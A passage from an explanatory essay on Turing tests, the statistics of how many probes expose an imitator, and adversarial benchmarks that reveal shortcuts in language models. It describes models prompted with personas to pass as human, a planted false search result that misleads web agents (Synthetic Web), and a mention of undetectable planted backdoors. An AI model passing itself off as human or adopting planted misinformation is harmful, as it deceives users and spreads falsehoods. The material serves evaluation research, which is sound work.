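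Rahimov and colleagues compared two versions of the test using one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. In the simple version, people chatted in a single window for two minutes and then said whether they had talked to a human or an AI, though it was always an AI. In the enhanced version, they had five minutes and two windows, one connected to a person. They also had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and earned a bonus for a correct answer. Accuracy rose from 68% to 93% when the model had no persona and from 44% to 71% when it had one.

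Time, format, screening and pay all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Rahimov and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the two windows, which let people compare a machine with a person directly. They also recommend experienced interrogators, but their own were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for small paid tasks. Their longer session lasted five minutes, the same limit Jones and Bergen's interrogators had when they failed.

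*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment in which judges who only read finished conversations labelled the machine's side correctly 47% of the time. When judges instead questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo live, all of them identified the machine, even though the researchers limited each conversation to 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. The readers, like the psychiatrists who read PARRY's interviews, couldn't ask questions. But the live judges also had a person to compare the machine with, so being able to ask questions may not fully explain their better results.

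| Study | Time | Interrogators | Model | Instructions to the model | How often interrogators took the machine for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | Up to 5 minutes | Students and paid online workers | GPT-4.5 | Slangy young persona | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | Up to 5 minutes | Students and paid online workers | GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen | Up to 5 minutes | Students and paid online workers | GPT-4o | No persona | 21% |
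| Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes | Paid online workers | GPT-5 | Slangy young persona | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit (14 minutes on average) | University members, no AI experts | GPT-4-Turbo | Student who writes formally | 3% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | 5 minutes | Paid online workers | Llama 3.2 1B | Persona with typos and slang | 29% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | 5 minutes | Paid online workers | Llama 3.2 1B | No persona | 7% |

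### Time, expertise, the model or the prompt?

Conversation length explains little of the spread in the table. Interrogators in New Zealand were nearly always right, while Jones and Bergen's second group did no better than chance, though both groups took about the same time on average. Rahimov and colleagues mention a study by Restrepo Echavarría in which nine of ten interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in about seven minutes over WhatsApp.

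Expertise doesn't explain it either. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the game with the machine, because Turing had said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how much people said they knew about language models, or how often they used chatbots. But this isn't much evidence about experts who have spent months looking for weaknesses in language models, whose experience differs from that of a student who uses ChatGPT every day. None of the three teams recruited such experts.

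The instructions made a large difference. In the same experiment, with the same pool of interrogators, GPT-4.5 scored twice as high with the persona as without it. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at the university, but also to answer "in formal language" in no more than two sentences while making frequent grammatical mistakes, which is not how most students chat. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models in a preliminary study and kept the persona that worked best. In the UC San Diego press release *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says it is "relatively easy" to prompt models to pass, which may be true once somebody has found a good prompt.

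The model matters as well. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It extended the earlier live experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo to a newer model, LLaMA-3-70B. Judges had told GPT-3.5-Turbo from a person every time, but they sometimes failed with LLaMA-3-70B. The researchers had also disabled the newer model's safeguards, which may have helped it. Mechanical Turk workers caught Llama 3.2 1B in most games, even when it had a persona. That model has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen used.

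Probes can stop working as models improve. In the earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble expressing human values and emotions, and judges could exploit this by asking about age or family. Questions about human experience were among the least useful against the newer models in Jones and Bergen's games. Hutchens had prepared his Loebner program for judges' usual tricks, but nobody had to prepare the language models for these questions.

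Better interrogators may still be possible. Zhang and colleagues trained simple programs to sort human from machine answers, and in most of their tasks these programs beat the untrained human judges. The machine answers therefore differed from human ones in ways the judges missed. Jones and Bergen propose paying interrogators for correct answers or letting them practise with feedback, which would show how much of the gap between judges and programs people can close.

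### A bet on two-hour interviews

A much stricter test dates from 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Each of three judges interviews four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours each, a total of 24 hours per trial. A session needs at least three trials. The candidates may invent their life stories.

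The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Two hours is eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longer games, so at the same pace a judge could ask the computer nearly ninety questions. A committee on which both sides have a seat chooses the judges, who don't have to be experts.

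The bet still appears to be open. Jones and Bergen's results can't settle it, because their games were far shorter and their interrogators weren't the committee's judges. Kurzweil, who stands to gain from an easy test, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode that he didn't think fifteen minutes would be enough. When Matthew_Barnett (2020) asked on the website Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, forecasters at one point put the chance at 85%. That figure measures opinion and can't show what ninety questions would reveal.

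### Humanlikeness is a different thing from ability

Cynthia Clay was taken for a machine in 1991 because she knew so much about Shakespeare. That was a poor inference, since no program at the time could have discussed the plays as she did. Extensive knowledge has since become good evidence that a witness is a machine. In Jones and Bergen's games, the verdicts that interrogators justified by a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. One interrogator, for example, judged a witness to be human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know".

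A correct answer can therefore count against a machine. Turing expected a good player to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and a model posing as a nineteen-year-old has to do the same in law, chemistry and medieval history. If it immediately gives the correct boiling point of an obscure solvent, the interrogator has evidence that the witness is a machine, but also that the machine knows some chemistry, so detecting it this way doesn't show that its competence is fake.

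The effect of the persona supports the same conclusion. It raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, but instructions to be shy and use slang can't have taught the model any mathematics. They changed its style and which abilities it displayed. Zhang and colleagues also found that how well a system imitated people was almost unrelated to its scores on the usual measures of AI performance.

Jones and Bergen accept that the test may measure humanlikeness rather than intelligence, but they deny that superficial tricks are enough to pass it. They argue that a machine has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with, and that using the right slang can't achieve that alone. They also concede that the people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. This weakens the argument, because GPT-4.5 was given a carefully chosen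 persona while the people were only asked to be themselves.

Rahimov and colleagues go further and say that a machine should never score above 50%, so any higher score means the experiment went wrong. Jones and Bergen have a better explanation, which is that interrogators can't observe humanlikeness directly and have to compare each witness with their idea of how people and machines behave. A machine can fit that idea of a person better than a real person who is stiff or unusually well informed. Scores may therefore change as people's ideas about AI change, even if the models stay the same.

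The test directly measures whether a model can pass for a human stranger in a fifteen-minute text chat with a member of the public. Several models can, which matters to anyone worried about fraud. But testing whether a model can do algebra requires giving it algebra problems, without telling it to act like someone who can't solve them.

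## How many questions does probability theory say are needed?

If a tester draws algebra problems at random, the number needed to tell whether a model can do algebra depends mostly on how often an imitator fails. Twenty problems can distinguish a model that solves half of all algebra problems from one that solves 90%, but it takes about 3,000 to be fairly sure of finding a flaw that affects one problem in a thousand. These figures assume that the imitator fails on some problems, but philosophers have imagined one that never fails.

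### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side always replies sensibly. To stay consistent, they might reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three, and so on until the hour is up.

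No question asked within the hour could expose the machine, because its programmers have already prepared a reply. Block nevertheless thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. Competence, in the sense applied to the two schoolchildren, is a weaker notion. The machine is competent at one-hour conversations, just as the memorised times table was enough for the shopkeeper. It would be a mistake, though, to expect a second hour of good conversation on the basis of the first.

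Block knew the table would be enormous. He used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposed that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. A conversation of a hundred such sentences could go in 10<sup>1500</sup> ways, which is more than there are particles in the universe. Block said his argument only needed the machine to be logically possible. He added that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the table could fit inside something the size of a head.

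### How long could a stored table last?

A tester cares more about machines that somebody could build. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated the longest conversation that a complete lookup table could cover if the table had to fit in the universe.

The table grows exponentially with the length of the test. If an interrogator can choose between 1,000 remarks on each turn, the table needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and a billion for the third. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so each extra bit of conversation doubles the table. English is predictable enough that a character carries only about one bit on average, so a table that covers *n* characters of conversation needs about 2<sup>*n*</sup> entries.

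Shieber then estimated how many bits the universe could hold. He assumed one bit for every cube 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across, roughly the scale below which physicists think storing anything would create a black hole. This gave 10<sup>184</sup> bits, which he rounded up to 10<sup>200</sup>. Because the table doubles with each character, it would reach that size at about 670 characters, or about 140 words. At an ordinary speaking rate of 200 words a minute, a conversation would exceed that length in less than a minute.

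The result hardly depends on the estimate of the universe's storage capacity. If the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the limit would rise to about 800 words, or four minutes of speech. The limit depends on how much people say rather than how long they take, so someone typing at 40 words a minute would need three and a half minutes to reach 140 words.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) added the time needed to fetch a reply. Shieber's original method, with newer figures for the age of the universe, gives a limit of 36.6 seconds. But a machine can't use an entry stored billions of light years away, because the signal wouldn't arrive before the conversation ended. If the machine uses only the storage that a signal can reach in time, the limit falls to about 27 seconds, and the size of the universe no longer matters.

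A memorising machine the size of the Earth could pass a test of 25.2 seconds, and one with a radius of a mile could pass a test of 23.1 seconds. Both figures assume the impossibly dense storage of the original estimate. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, the mile-radius machine could pass a test of only 5.6 seconds. Shieber wrote in a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a memorising machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds", which is closer to 5.6 seconds than to the 27 seconds he derived from physics alone.

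### Complete tables and smaller imitators

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a separate count in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He limited the judge to 500 characters per turn, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, which still left about 10<sup>367</sup> things the judge could type on a single turn. Over fifty turns, that makes 10<sup>18,350</sup> possible conversations. McDermott gives 10<sup>17,500</sup>, apparently a multiplication error, but a lookup table of either size could not exist.

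McDermott also explains how a program can work with fewer stored replies. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks the program to remember it. A complete table needs one set of later replies for Pradeep, another for Fred and another for Michio. A program that saves the name in a memory slot can use one set for all of them. McDermott doesn't allow such devices in Block's machine, because someone who added enough of them to pass a Turing test would be doing research in artificial intelligence and no longer have a trivial program.

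Shieber's limit therefore rules out complete tables but not other imitators. Block had suggested one such imitator, a hybrid that combined a fairly small table with tricks like ELIZA's. Joseph Weintraub's winning program of 1991 was roughly this kind of hybrid.

A similar calculation is possible for a language model. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that interrogators couldn't tell from people in fifteen-minute conversations, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A complete table of that size would cover only about 43 characters of conversation, or eight or nine words. The model must therefore use rules that apply to many conversations. It still takes probes to find out whether those rules work across the whole range claimed for the model.

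### Passing most of a random sample

Shieber's 2007 paper also shows how to test an imitator that fails on part of the range. He borrowed the idea from *interactive proofs*, in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose someone claims to know that two huge networks of points and lines have different structures. A sceptic secretly picks one, redraws it with the points shuffled and asks which it was. If the structures differ, someone who can recognise them will always answer correctly. If they are the same, every answer is a guess with a one in two chance of being right, so the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 1 in 1,024.

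When testing a general ability, the tester wants to know how much of its range a system covers. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If three out of four darts land on red, the patch may still be small, but if 75 out of 100 do, the patch almost certainly covers more than half of the board.

Suppose a system can correctly answer half of the questions in the range, and the tester will pass it if it gets at least 75% of *k* random probes right. On average it will make *k*/2 mistakes, but to pass it can make at most half that many, *k*/4. By the Chernoff bound, if probes are independent and the expected number of mistakes is μ, the chance of making (1 − δ)μ mistakes or fewer is at most e<sup>−μδ²/2</sup>. Here μ is *k*/2 and δ is 1/2, so the chance of a false pass is below e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>. The chance is even smaller for a system that can answer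 less than half of the questions.

| Random probes | Limit from the formula | Figure Shieber prints | Actual chance that a system covering exactly half passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | None | 2% |
| 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 300 | 1 in 140 million | 1 in 10<sup>10</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>58</sup> |

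Shieber's figure for 300 probes is wrong. He writes that if all of humanity took such a test we should expect no false passes, but his formula gives about fifty. It takes 368 probes for the formula to give a probability of 1 in 10<sup>10</sup>. His conclusion still holds, because the formula is very conservative and the actual chance is far smaller than the one he printed.

The last column also shows that a useful test can be short. With twenty random probes and a pass mark of fifteen, a system that covers half of the range passes about 2% of the time, and one that covers 90% fails about 1% of the time.

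But the gap between those two systems is wide. Shieber allows that someone might want 80% coverage before calling an ability general, and that some intelligent people might manage only 85%. He is right that narrowing the gap only changes a constant in the exponent, but the number of probes needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. Separating 80% from 85% with a 5% chance of error each way takes about 620 probes.

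The formula gives the chance that an imitator would pass, not the chance that a system that has passed is an imitator. Shieber moves from one to the other without comment. Suppose a thousand imitators, each covering half of the range, take the twenty-question test along with one competent system. About twenty-one of the imitators will pass, so a system that has passed is probably an imitator. With 100 questions and the same 75% pass mark, probably none of the imitators would pass. A tester who expects most candidates to be imitators therefore needs a longer test.

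### When the system makes no mistakes

When a system passes every probe, the tester wants to know how often it might still fail. If it fails on a fraction *p* of the range, the chance that it passes *n* random probes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A pupil who has memorised the times table only up to 12 × 12 but claims to know it up to 13 × 13 will get a random question from the larger table wrong about 15% of the time. It therefore takes nineteen such questions to bring the chance that the pupil answers them all correctly below 5%.

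When *p* is small, the chance of a clean run is close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. This gives the *rule of three*, which statisticians use in medical trials. If *n* random probes produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That bound is about 10% after 30 clean answers and 1% after 300.

A tester needs about 3,000 random probes to have a 95% chance of hitting a flaw that affects one question in 1,000. After 1,000 probes, the tester still has a 37% chance of having missed it. If the system makes one mistake and the tester still wants to show that it fails on fewer than one question in 1,000, the tester needs about 4,700 probes in total. The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous ability that a model shows only rarely.

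Turing tests are very short by this standard. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, interrogators asked each witness about eleven questions. Even if those questions had been a random sample and the machine had answered them all well, it might have failed on nearly a quarter of the range. The roughly ninety questions that a judge could ask in a two-hour interview under Kurzweil's bet would reduce this to about 3%. Judges don't choose questions at random, and a good one would do better by following up on odd answers.

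### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An examiner who planned to ask 100 questions has little reason to continue if the first three answers are absurd. The statistician Abraham Wald formalized this idea in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), which developed a test in which the number of observations depends on the results so far.

The tester starts with two hypotheses, for instance that the system is competent and that it is an imitator. After each answer, the tester divides the probability of that answer under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second, then multiplies together the ratios from all the answers so far. For a 5% chance of error each way, the tester passes the system when the combined ratio reaches 19 to 1 in favour of competence and fails it when the ratio reaches 19 to 1 in favour of imitation.

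Suppose a competent system gets 95% of all questions right, and an imitator gets 90% of ordinary questions right but only 10% of the questions on which its shortcut fails.

| | Ordinary probes | Targeted probes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a competent system is right | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that the imitator is right | 90% | 10% |
| Effect of a right answer on the ratio | Multiplies it by 1.06 | Multiplies it by 9.5 |
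| Effect of a wrong answer on the ratio | Halves it | Divides it by 18 |
| Average probes needed if the system is competent | About 160 | About 2 |
| Average probes needed if the system is an imitator | About 130 | About 2 |

With ordinary questions, each right answer adds very little evidence of competence. A system that makes no mistakes passes after 55 questions, but each wrong answer cancels about thirteen right ones.

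The averages are easier to work out in logarithms, because then the tester adds instead of multiplying. A right answer adds 0.054, a wrong one subtracts 0.693, and the test stops when the total reaches 2.94 or −2.94. A competent system is right 95% of the time, so it gains an average of 0.95 × 0.054 − 0.05 × 0.693, or about 0.0167, per question. Since 5% of tests end at the wrong boundary, its average final total is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0167 gives roughly 160 questions. The imitator loses an average of about 0.0207 per question, so its test takes about 130 questions.

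A fixed-length test would need about 290 ordinary questions for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. An unlucky run can still take much longer than average.

Choosing better questions shortens the test far more than stopping early does. Two right answers to targeted questions raise the likelihood ratio to about 90, well past the pass mark. A wrong first answer lowers it to 1/18, just short of the threshold for identifying an imitator, so the tester has to ask again. Most tests end after the second question, and the average is 2.2 questions.

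This supports part of what Floridi and colleagues claimed after the 2008 Loebner contest. Two questions can be enough to expose a machine if they are the right ones and the interrogator knows how a competent witness and an imitator would each answer.

### The cost of finding the shortcut

An interrogator who doesn't know the shortcut has to find it first. Suppose the interrogator has a list of suspicions, such as pronoun swapping, keyword matching or weak arithmetic, and tests each one with its own targeted questions. At 2.2 questions per suspicion, a list of twenty takes about 44 questions if the system is competent. If the right suspicion comes after sixty or seventy wrong ones, the interrogator has used as many questions as the ordinary test needs.

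A long list of suspicions also raises the risk of failing a competent system. In the example, a competent system makes occasional mistakes, and it has about a 0.75% chance of making enough of them on any one suspicion to look like an imitator. Over twenty suspicions, the chance of this happening at least once rises to about 14%. An interrogator who finds an apparent weakness on the twentieth attempt should therefore ask a few more questions of the same kind before reporting it.

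An interrogator with no suspicions can still find the shortcut by chance. If the shortcut fails on one ordinary question in 100, the interrogator needs 100 random questions on average to reach the first failure, and about 300 to be 95% sure of reaching one. If it fails on one in 1,000, those numbers rise to 1,000 and about 3,000. The interrogator then has to notice that the wrong answer is part of a pattern. Targeted questions take little effort once somebody has done this search, as Hutchens did by reading the transcripts of every earlier Loebner contest.

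Sometimes failures follow a pattern, so fewer questions can find them. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 language models to count identical items, such as a long row of *a*'s separated by commas. The models counted almost perfectly up to a certain length and then suddenly failed. The limit was 50 items for the median measurement and 627 for the best, although the test could run to 3,000.

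A model with a limit of 50 would pass almost any number of questions about shorter rows. If the questions covered every length up to 3,000 equally, about 98% would fall beyond its limit, and the first or second would probably expose it. A tester could also find the limit in about twelve questions by trying 1,500 items, then 750, and halving the remaining interval each time. Dai and Fan instead tried every length in ascending order, and in 284 of their 296 measurements the first wrong answer was an isolated slip. One such slip could send the halving search in the wrong direction, so the tester would have to repeat questions.

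### Forty one-word answers

A few probes are also enough when the tester knows all the alternatives in advance. Parikh (2026) showed in *Forty Questions* that one-word answers to questions such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet" can reveal which language model is giving them. None of the answers is right or wrong. The method works because models tend to repeat their answers, and these can differ from one model to another. For example, one model may repeatedly say "petrichor" where most say "lavender".

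Parikh asked 94 models 96 such questions, several times each, and counted how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unnamed model from a new set of answers, the method calculates how likely each of the 94 models would be to give those answers and picks the most likely one. This is close to Wald's running ratio, but with 94 hypotheses instead of two and a fixed number of questions.

Parikh's method picked the right model 28% of the time with five answers, 54.5% with ten, 78% with twenty and 92.5% with forty, compared with 1.1% for guessing. If every answer were a perfectly reliable yes or no that split the remaining models in half, seven questions would be enough, because seven halvings can distinguish 128 possibilities. The method needs more because many of the models' most common answers are the same, and a model doesn't always give the same answer when asked again.

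Choosing the questions helped, though much less than in the example with the known shortcut. Ten selected questions, asked twice each, identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. No single question picks out one model from the other 93, so there is less to gain from choosing well. Asking twenty questions twice identified the right model 90.7% of the time, almost as often as asking forty once.

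A small change in the instructions made the habits harder to recognise. When Parikh told fourteen of the models "You are Ava, a friendly assistant", accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points. The drop was smaller when Parikh repeated each question more often.

The method also depends on having the right model on the list. Parikh tested 96 connections that companies offered to 13 openly available models, and 92 matched the model claimed. One sold as Llama 4 Maverick turned out to be Gemma 4. For two of the others, the best match changed between runs, so Parikh did not conclude that it was the model behind the connection. A method that chooses between 94 known models will pick the nearest one even if the real one is missing. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut has a similar problem, because the true explanation may not be among those they suspect.

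### When the numbers mislead

These calculations assume that the probes are independent. Suppose a tester writes thirty questions and makes ten versions of each by changing the names and numbers. If the system always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the 300 probes provide only as much evidence as thirty. Passing every probe then puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 10% rather than 1%. If results are only partly correlated across versions, the bound lies between these two figures.

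Shieber gives an extreme example in which a second test adds nothing. A six-line program takes part in two Turing tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other. Both judges have a sensible conversation and may conclude that the program is intelligent, although they have only been talking to each other.

How the questions are chosen can make the evidence weaker or stronger. Shieber warns about "cooked demos", in which the questioner stays with subjects the program is known to handle. The transcript looks convincing to an outsider, who can't tell how the questions were chosen. He also notes that a judge who bases each test on earlier results can, in theory, make far fewer errors than random sampling would. The formula doesn't cover that kind of judge, and it would greatly overstate the evidence from a cooked demo.

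The tester also has to sample from some collection of realistic questions, and the result applies only to questions like those in the collection. Shieber writes of sampling evenly from all possible sequences of remarks, but McDermott points out that nearly all strings of 500 characters are gibberish, so this wouldn't be useful in practice. Cases that would expose a system, like the detours in the Manhattan taxi experiment, may hardly ever occur in a realistic collection. This is why builders of adversarial benchmarks write questions that ordinary collections lack.

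A flaw can also be deliberate. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant flaws that no feasible amount of outside testing would find.

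## How do benchmark builders write questions that expose a shortcut?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare systems. The questions usually come from the same source as the systems' training material, so a shortcut that worked in training often works on the benchmark too. To expose the shortcut, builders guess what it is and write questions on which it gives the wrong answer. They then give the questions to people, because if people also fail, the questions may be unclear. Finally, they compare a system's scores on the new questions and on ordinary ones. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the system relies on the shortcut.

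### One question worked through

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied this method to a task in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first guarantees the second. This is an easy item:

> The judge was paid by the actor.
> The actor paid the judge.

The correct answer is yes. A system could reach it by understanding who paid whom, or by saying yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

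McCoy and colleagues suspected that systems were matching words, because word matching rarely failed in training. The systems had learned from MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. In 2,419 of those pairs, the first sentence contained every word of the second, and "yes" was the correct answer for 2,158 (89%). About half of the exceptions had a word like "not" in the first sentence only, so a system could handle them with one extra rule about negation.

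The adversarial version swaps the judge and the actor in the first sentence:

> The actor was paid by the judge.
> The actor paid the judge.

Every word still matches, so the shortcut still gives yes. But now the judge did the paying, and the correct answer is no.

The researchers also tried to keep systems from reaching the right answer in other ways. A system might reject "the book read the student" just because books don't read, so they used only people, and actions that either person could plausibly do to the other. A program then filled in templates with different occupations and verbs to make 30,000 items, half of which have the answer yes. The full test, HANS, covers word matching and two narrower versions of it. The best system they tried was BERT, a language model from Google, which scored 84% on ordinary MNLI items.

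| Shortcut | Example on which it fails | BERT's score when the answer is yes | BERT's score when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes if all the words match | "The actor was paid by the judge" / "The actor paid the judge" | 95% | 16% |
| Say yes if the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Say yes if the second sentence is a complete clause of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

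BERT answered yes to practically every item like the one about the judge, whether the right answer was yes or no. Three linguists who hadn't seen HANS before scored 97% on a sample of the whole test. Paid online workers scored 76%, well below the 92% that such workers had scored on ordinary items, so HANS is harder for people too. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so word matching can't explain their mistakes.

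If the linguists' 3% error rate holds for the swapped sentences, a word matcher is about 33 times as likely as a linguist to get one wrong, so a single mistake is enough to exceed the 19-to-1 threshold in Wald's test.

### Pairs with opposite answers

The idea of changing one detail to flip the answer is older than HANS. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, some of whom helped build the challenge, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Levesque wanted a test that was trivial to mark and hard to game, unlike the conversations in the Loebner contests. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The system has to say what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from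 the trophy to the suitcase.

The tester shows the system one of the two sentences, chosen at random. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as picking the nearest noun, gives the same answer to both and is right half the time. Levesque also excluded pairs that a system could solve by association. For example, a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast would be unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

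Good Winograd schema pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, produced about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences. Systems did badly on them for years. The best of six entries in a 2016 competition scored 58% on a related set of pronoun questions. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance score on the original sentences was 57.1%, in 2018. A year later, a language model with extra training on similar sentences scored 90.1%.

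The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in a 2011 email to Davis, saying that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Researchers later found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the collection were flawed because association was enough to resolve them. In one, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and the speaker now has to get "it" repaired. A program can pick the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees.

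But those 37 sentences can't account for the score of 90.1%. A system that solved all of them by association and guessed the rest would average about 57%. Kocijan and colleagues put more weight on experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who tightened the scoring and changed the training to remove several suspected advantages. The models' scores then dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving Winograd schemas isn't a substitute for common sense. Part of the problem is that a few hundred sentences cover very little of what people mean by common sense, though a system that gets nine pronouns in ten right may well be competent at pronouns.

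In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues extended the idea to existing benchmarks with "contrast sets". Experts on ten benchmarks, often the people who had built them, made small edits to real test questions, usually changing the correct answer. Models' scores were up to 25% lower on the edited questions. Experts making such edits don't need to know exactly what the shortcut is, because any rule that ignores the edited detail will fail.

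How testers score the pairs also matters. BERT answered yes to nearly every judge-and-actor item, which gave it an average of 50%, the same as random guessing would. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) proposes a score that distinguishes the two, called the *competence floor*. It is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is no. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that flips a coin has a floor of about 0.5.

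One benchmark tests words such as "might" and "probably". In one question, the model reads that Savir might be at a party and must decide whether he probably will be. The smallest Qwen 3 model answered 54.8% of all questions correctly, but its floor was just under 0.1 because it nearly always answered yes. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the highest was 0.675, for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

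These floors probably understate what the better models can do. Many of the questions contain negations, including "Does it not follow that…?", which English speakers often use to invite agreement. Accuracy on that wording was 29.2%. Counting only the questions without a negation raises Gemma 4 31B's floor to 0.977 and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.570 to 0.870. The weak models still score low, and only ten of the 29 are above 0.5. Hasan and colleagues had no human baseline, so it's hard to say whether the trouble with negation comes more from the models or from the questions. They also switched off or reduced the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results apply to quick answers.

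### Adding something misleading

Benchmark builders can also expose a shortcut by keeping the question unchanged and adding a tempting wrong answer to the passage. Jia and Liang (2017) did this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* with SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They suspected that systems looked for a sentence that shared words with the question and took the answer from it.

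Jia and Liang took a paragraph that says John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, paired with a question asking which quarterback was 38 in that game. They added this sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The new sentence is about a different man, number and game, so a careful reader can ignore it. A leading system of the time changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

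A program drafted these sentences by changing the names, numbers and some other words in the question, inventing an answer of the right type and turning the result into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that actually answered the question. The scoring gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one. Across sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100, while people's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5.

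That comparison exaggerates the effect for both groups, because Jia and Liang tried up to five added sentences for each question and counted only the one that led to the worst answer. When they added a single sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the sixteen systems averaged 46.6. People therefore lost about 3 points, while the systems lost about 29. In the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence.

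In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built a benchmark for AI agents that search the internet. They used GPT-5 to generate four small imitation webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, full of invented laws, companies and events. They removed every question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts. In the adversarial condition, they added one false article at the top of the agent's first list of search results and changed nothing else.

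One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law. Four articles on different sites give it as $2.5 million. The planted article calls this a common mistake, claims the real figure is $8.7 million, and cites a study that appears nowhere else. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

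| | Ordinary search results | One false article at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

The agents could make up to 100 rounds of searches and reads, but GPT-5 averaged about six and a half with or without the false article. The instructions also told the agents to be sceptical and compare sources.

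The human figures come from only 50 questions about one of the four webs. Annotators answered each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered the true answer from the first time. Shah and Ozgur present the result only as a check that people can find the answers, and it is good enough for that purpose.

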